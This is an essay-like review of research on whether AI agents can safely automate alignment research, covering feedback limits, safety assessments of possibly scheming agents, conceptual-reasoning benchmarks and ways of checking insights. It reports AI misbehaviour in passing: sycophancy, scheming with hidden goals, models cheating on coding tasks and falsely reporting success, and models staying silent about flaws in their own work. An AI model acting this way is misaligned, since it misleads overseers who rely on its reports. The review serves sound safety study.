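When small mistakes add little to the loss, the bound can be too weak to be informative. In one of Cao's examples, the learner ranks a list, and its loss is the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order. For ten items and one bit of feedback, the bound implies only that the learner will get at least 2% of pairs wrong on average. If all orders are equally likely and the learner knows only which of two items the person prefers, it will get at least 43% wrong on average.

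Cao suggests that the bottleneck may explain sycophancy. Once a model has learned everything the feedback reveals about what people want, further training can only fit quirks of the feedback, such as raters' liking for agreement. This is plausible, but Cao leaves measuring the capacity of real feedback to future work. A model can ask fewer questions by choosing ones that split the remaining possibilities evenly, but it still needs people to answer when nothing they have already said or done implies the answer.

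### Judging whether a system is safe

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on the right answer, as they do about proofs, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree or nobody can say exactly what makes an answer good. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus, but the paper is about those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Its main example is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that a new agent is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden goal).

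An ideal reasoner who had the agent's weights and knew what situations the agent would meet could work out how it would behave. Human assessors can't do this calculation, and they have no safe way to observe the behavior. More computation can help them predict it, but they also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and computation can't settle that because it depends on what people want.

Even a collection of correct papers can lead to a wrong assessment. Suppose an assessor begins by thinking that an agent is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers then report favourable results, each twice as likely if the agent is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to 0.1%. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how agents behave. If there is still a 10% chance that this theory is false and the papers therefore show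 nothing, the probability of scheming is about

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5%,

or about fifty times as high. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions too, and assessors may not know which ones.

Human research has the same weakness, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in agents' work to be harder to find, partly because developers train agents on human approval. Suppose half of an agent's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Then 90% of the errors they miss will be subtle. If developers reward the agent for approved work, they discourage obvious errors but leave most of the subtle ones.

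Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. Reviewers will have less time to notice such mistakes if agents produce far more research than people do. If agents also invent their own measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it. Eventually, an argument for the safety of a very capable system may use concepts that no human can follow.

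Science usually survives errors of judgement because later work corrects them. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Correction is slower in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents need to make these judgements reliably from the start.

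The point about correlated evidence is strong because it applies no matter who does the research. The claim that agents' errors will be harder to spot is more of a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. They admit that reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily, and they don't compare hidden errors in human and agent research of similar quality. Agents' work is in some ways easier to review, because anyone with the code and logs can rerun an experiment or ask a model from another company to look for mistakes. But that model's review may be less independent than it seems, because Bao and colleagues found that models from different companies produce very similar hypotheses.

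### Can people avoid the hardest judgements?

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he tracks progress with automated audits like Petri's. By this measure, which he calls very imperfect, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025. Fairly simple additions to the training data brought one group of harmful behaviours by agents close to zero.

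He grants that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. He also reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team's supervision research concentrated on them for much of 2025. He is optimistic because he sets a smaller goal than having people align a superintelligence themselves. They need only build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He expects people to understand this model's work because it will be in their own field.

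Leike thinks agents can do much of the research without solving the problem of fuzzy tasks first. Agents can try to raise a score where researchers have one, such as the performance gap recovered. If the research depends on taste, they could try many ideas, filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments. He adds that taste-based decisions take up only a very small part of his team's research time.

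Repeating an experiment can expose a lucky result but not a flaw in the measure, because every repetition uses the same measure. A quick decision, such as which approach to use for a large search, can also matter more than months of work. A commenter on Leike's post further objects that fuzzy decisions occur throughout apparently crisp work, such as choosing what to plot or which patterns to report. Most of these choices probably matter little, but reviewers can't always tell which ones are important.

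In mathematics, too, being an expert in a field no longer guarantees that someone can read a model's work in it unaided. Even a specialist like Moshkovitz needed an AI model's help to read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, though part of the trouble was bad writing, which models may soon correct.

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check a score. In normal science, they ask whether experiments or mathematics support a claim. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can only think and argue. Relativity introduced new concepts, but it does not count as conceptual research under this definition because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A safety case is at least partly conceptual because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

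He is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, and proposes using it to develop ways of checking conceptual work. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Researchers could then test whether physicists who don't know string theory can reach those results with the model's help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether a checking method helps readers find them.

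Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar tests but disagree with Carlsmith mainly about how much success would prove. Suppose a model does well on physics problems of difficulty 1 and, without further training, on problems of difficulty 2. Carlsmith would count this as evidence about difficulty 3, where nobody can check the answers. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly measure how well an ability carries over to tasks whose results people can't evaluate. For instance, if developers train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, its understanding of honesty may be no better than the tests. Success at increasing levels of difficulty is weaker evidence if the next level differs in kind, such as when a model becomes able to recognise that it is being tested.

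A commenter on LessWrong's page for *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that researchers who make AI more capable have an easier task, because they can eventually judge their work by objective measures such as revenue, and they can recover from a failure and try again. The commenter infers that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment.

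### How well do models do conceptual work?

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on how hard evaluation is. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal had four reviewers, who first worked alone and then discussed their scores in pairs.

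The researchers' preferences between proposals agreed 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, about what chance would produce. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after a discussion, where it reached 68%. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

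Evaluating a proposal was therefore difficult for people as well as models. A higher benchmark score would show that a model shares experts' preferences, but not that those preferences lead to good research, because the labels don't include the results of carrying out the proposals. Some of the models' failures may be easy to correct. Despite instructions not to, the models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question in its prompt. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

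Models do better at judging single arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three tests:

- rating 1,461 arguments against positions in subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, where the score depends on agreement with expert ratings;
- giving consistent answers, for example by never calling "A and B" more probable than A alone;
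- answering 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory.

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the combined index, where random guessing scores 0. The estimated ceiling is about 91, because even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with noisy human ratings. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Fable 5 was already right 98% of the time on decision theory, where the answers mostly follow from definitions.

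The first test depends heavily on the judgement of one expert, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the arguments, although other researchers supplied about a third of the 2,140 ratings. The consistency test is useful for fuzzy questions because it does not need an expert's answer. A program can find a contradiction in a model's beliefs without identifying which belief is wrong. But a model can pass this test if its beliefs are wrong but consistent with each other.

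Researchers who try to use models for new theory report less success. In a LessWrong discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a colleague of the researcher David Lorell wrote that Lorell tries to give work to a model at least once a day. The colleague said the models served mainly as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to a problem. They also wrote useful code and occasionally completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they strung together words that sounded relevant but made no sense. Asked about the newer models Fable and Sol, a participant testing both replied that it was too early to tell, though they were better at what earlier models could already do fairly well.

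This is one team's experience, and models have proved famous conjectures. But those conjectures were already stated precisely, whereas people in agent foundations are often still looking for the right definitions. In 2025, Carlsmith did find models helpful for thinking through conceptual questions, but helping a philosopher examine an argument is easier than inventing a definition that a new theory can use.

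MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test of open-ended research in AI. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The causes included poor judgement of what was worth publishing, trouble backing out of failed approaches, and uncreative responses to flaws in the research design. The sample is small, and the original researchers may have favoured their own approach. Even so, the problems resemble those in agent foundations, because the agents could carry out a plan but had trouble recognising when a plan was bad.

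### Insights that people cannot check

V-information measures how much information a limited predictor can get from data. A human reader is also a limited predictor, with a few hours, a small working memory and one person's education. If checking a correct alignment argument takes more than that, the argument adds little to what the reader can justifiably believe.

Suppose a reader accepts 90% of correct arguments but also 80% of wrong ones, because both kinds are long and persuasive. If half of the arguments are correct, the reader's verdict provides only about 0.014 bits of information about whether an argument is correct, compared with 1 bit from a perfect check.

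Scientists seldom rely on one reader. Hallgren, in *Jonas Hallgren's Shortform*, complains that discussions of automated safety research ignore this, and recommends systems that do not depend on any single person. If ten independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing an error, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 3%. But adding reviewers will not help if the error is of a kind that people don't notice, so the group also needs members with different methods and backgrounds.

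Formal proof can fully settle some questions. Nobody is likely to read the whole Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but a reader who trusts the checker only has to understand the statement. In alignment, the statement may be the hardest part. "This program never sends money without a password" is fairly easy to write in a formal language, but "This agent never manipulates its user" requires a definition of manipulation that matches what people object to, and assumptions about how users respond. A proof checker can't verify that the definition or the assumptions are right.

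A certificate also shows that a theorem is true without giving the reader the ideas needed for the next problem. An explanation can provide them by replacing a long calculation with concepts the reader can reuse. But an explanation can also make a false claim more convincing, so readers need a way to test whether they have learned anything. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test for large collections of research. An agent would write a few new papers that capture what the collection contains, and it would be scored on how well a second agent could predict the collection's conclusions from those papers alone. Researchers could run the same test with human readers. A high score would show that the new papers are faithful to the original research, though the original research could still be wrong.

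Another approach is debate, in which two models argue about a claim and a person judges the step they disagree on. This can save the person a lot of reading if the claim depends on a chain of deductions, because one bad step breaks the chain. But a safety assessment usually depends on many uncertain and related pieces of evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate don't show how to combine them.

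People can sometimes benefit from an insight without understanding it. If a model invents a training method and nobody can follow its reasoning, developers can still try the method and measure its effect. When they can neither test a claim nor follow the reasoning behind it, they have to rely on what they know about the source. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes an alibi partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing such a detailed story. The same story would be weaker evidence if it came from a more capable liar.

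In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), the alignment researcher Seth Herd says that models are better at saying things that sound right than things that are right. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, explains that reinforcement learning can discourage a model from pointing out problems in its own work, because admitting them would lower its reward. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model hadn't mentioned, though it identified them immediately when asked. The model could already do the necessary reasoning in those cases, but people benefited only because they knew what to ask. The researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for deciding whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently.
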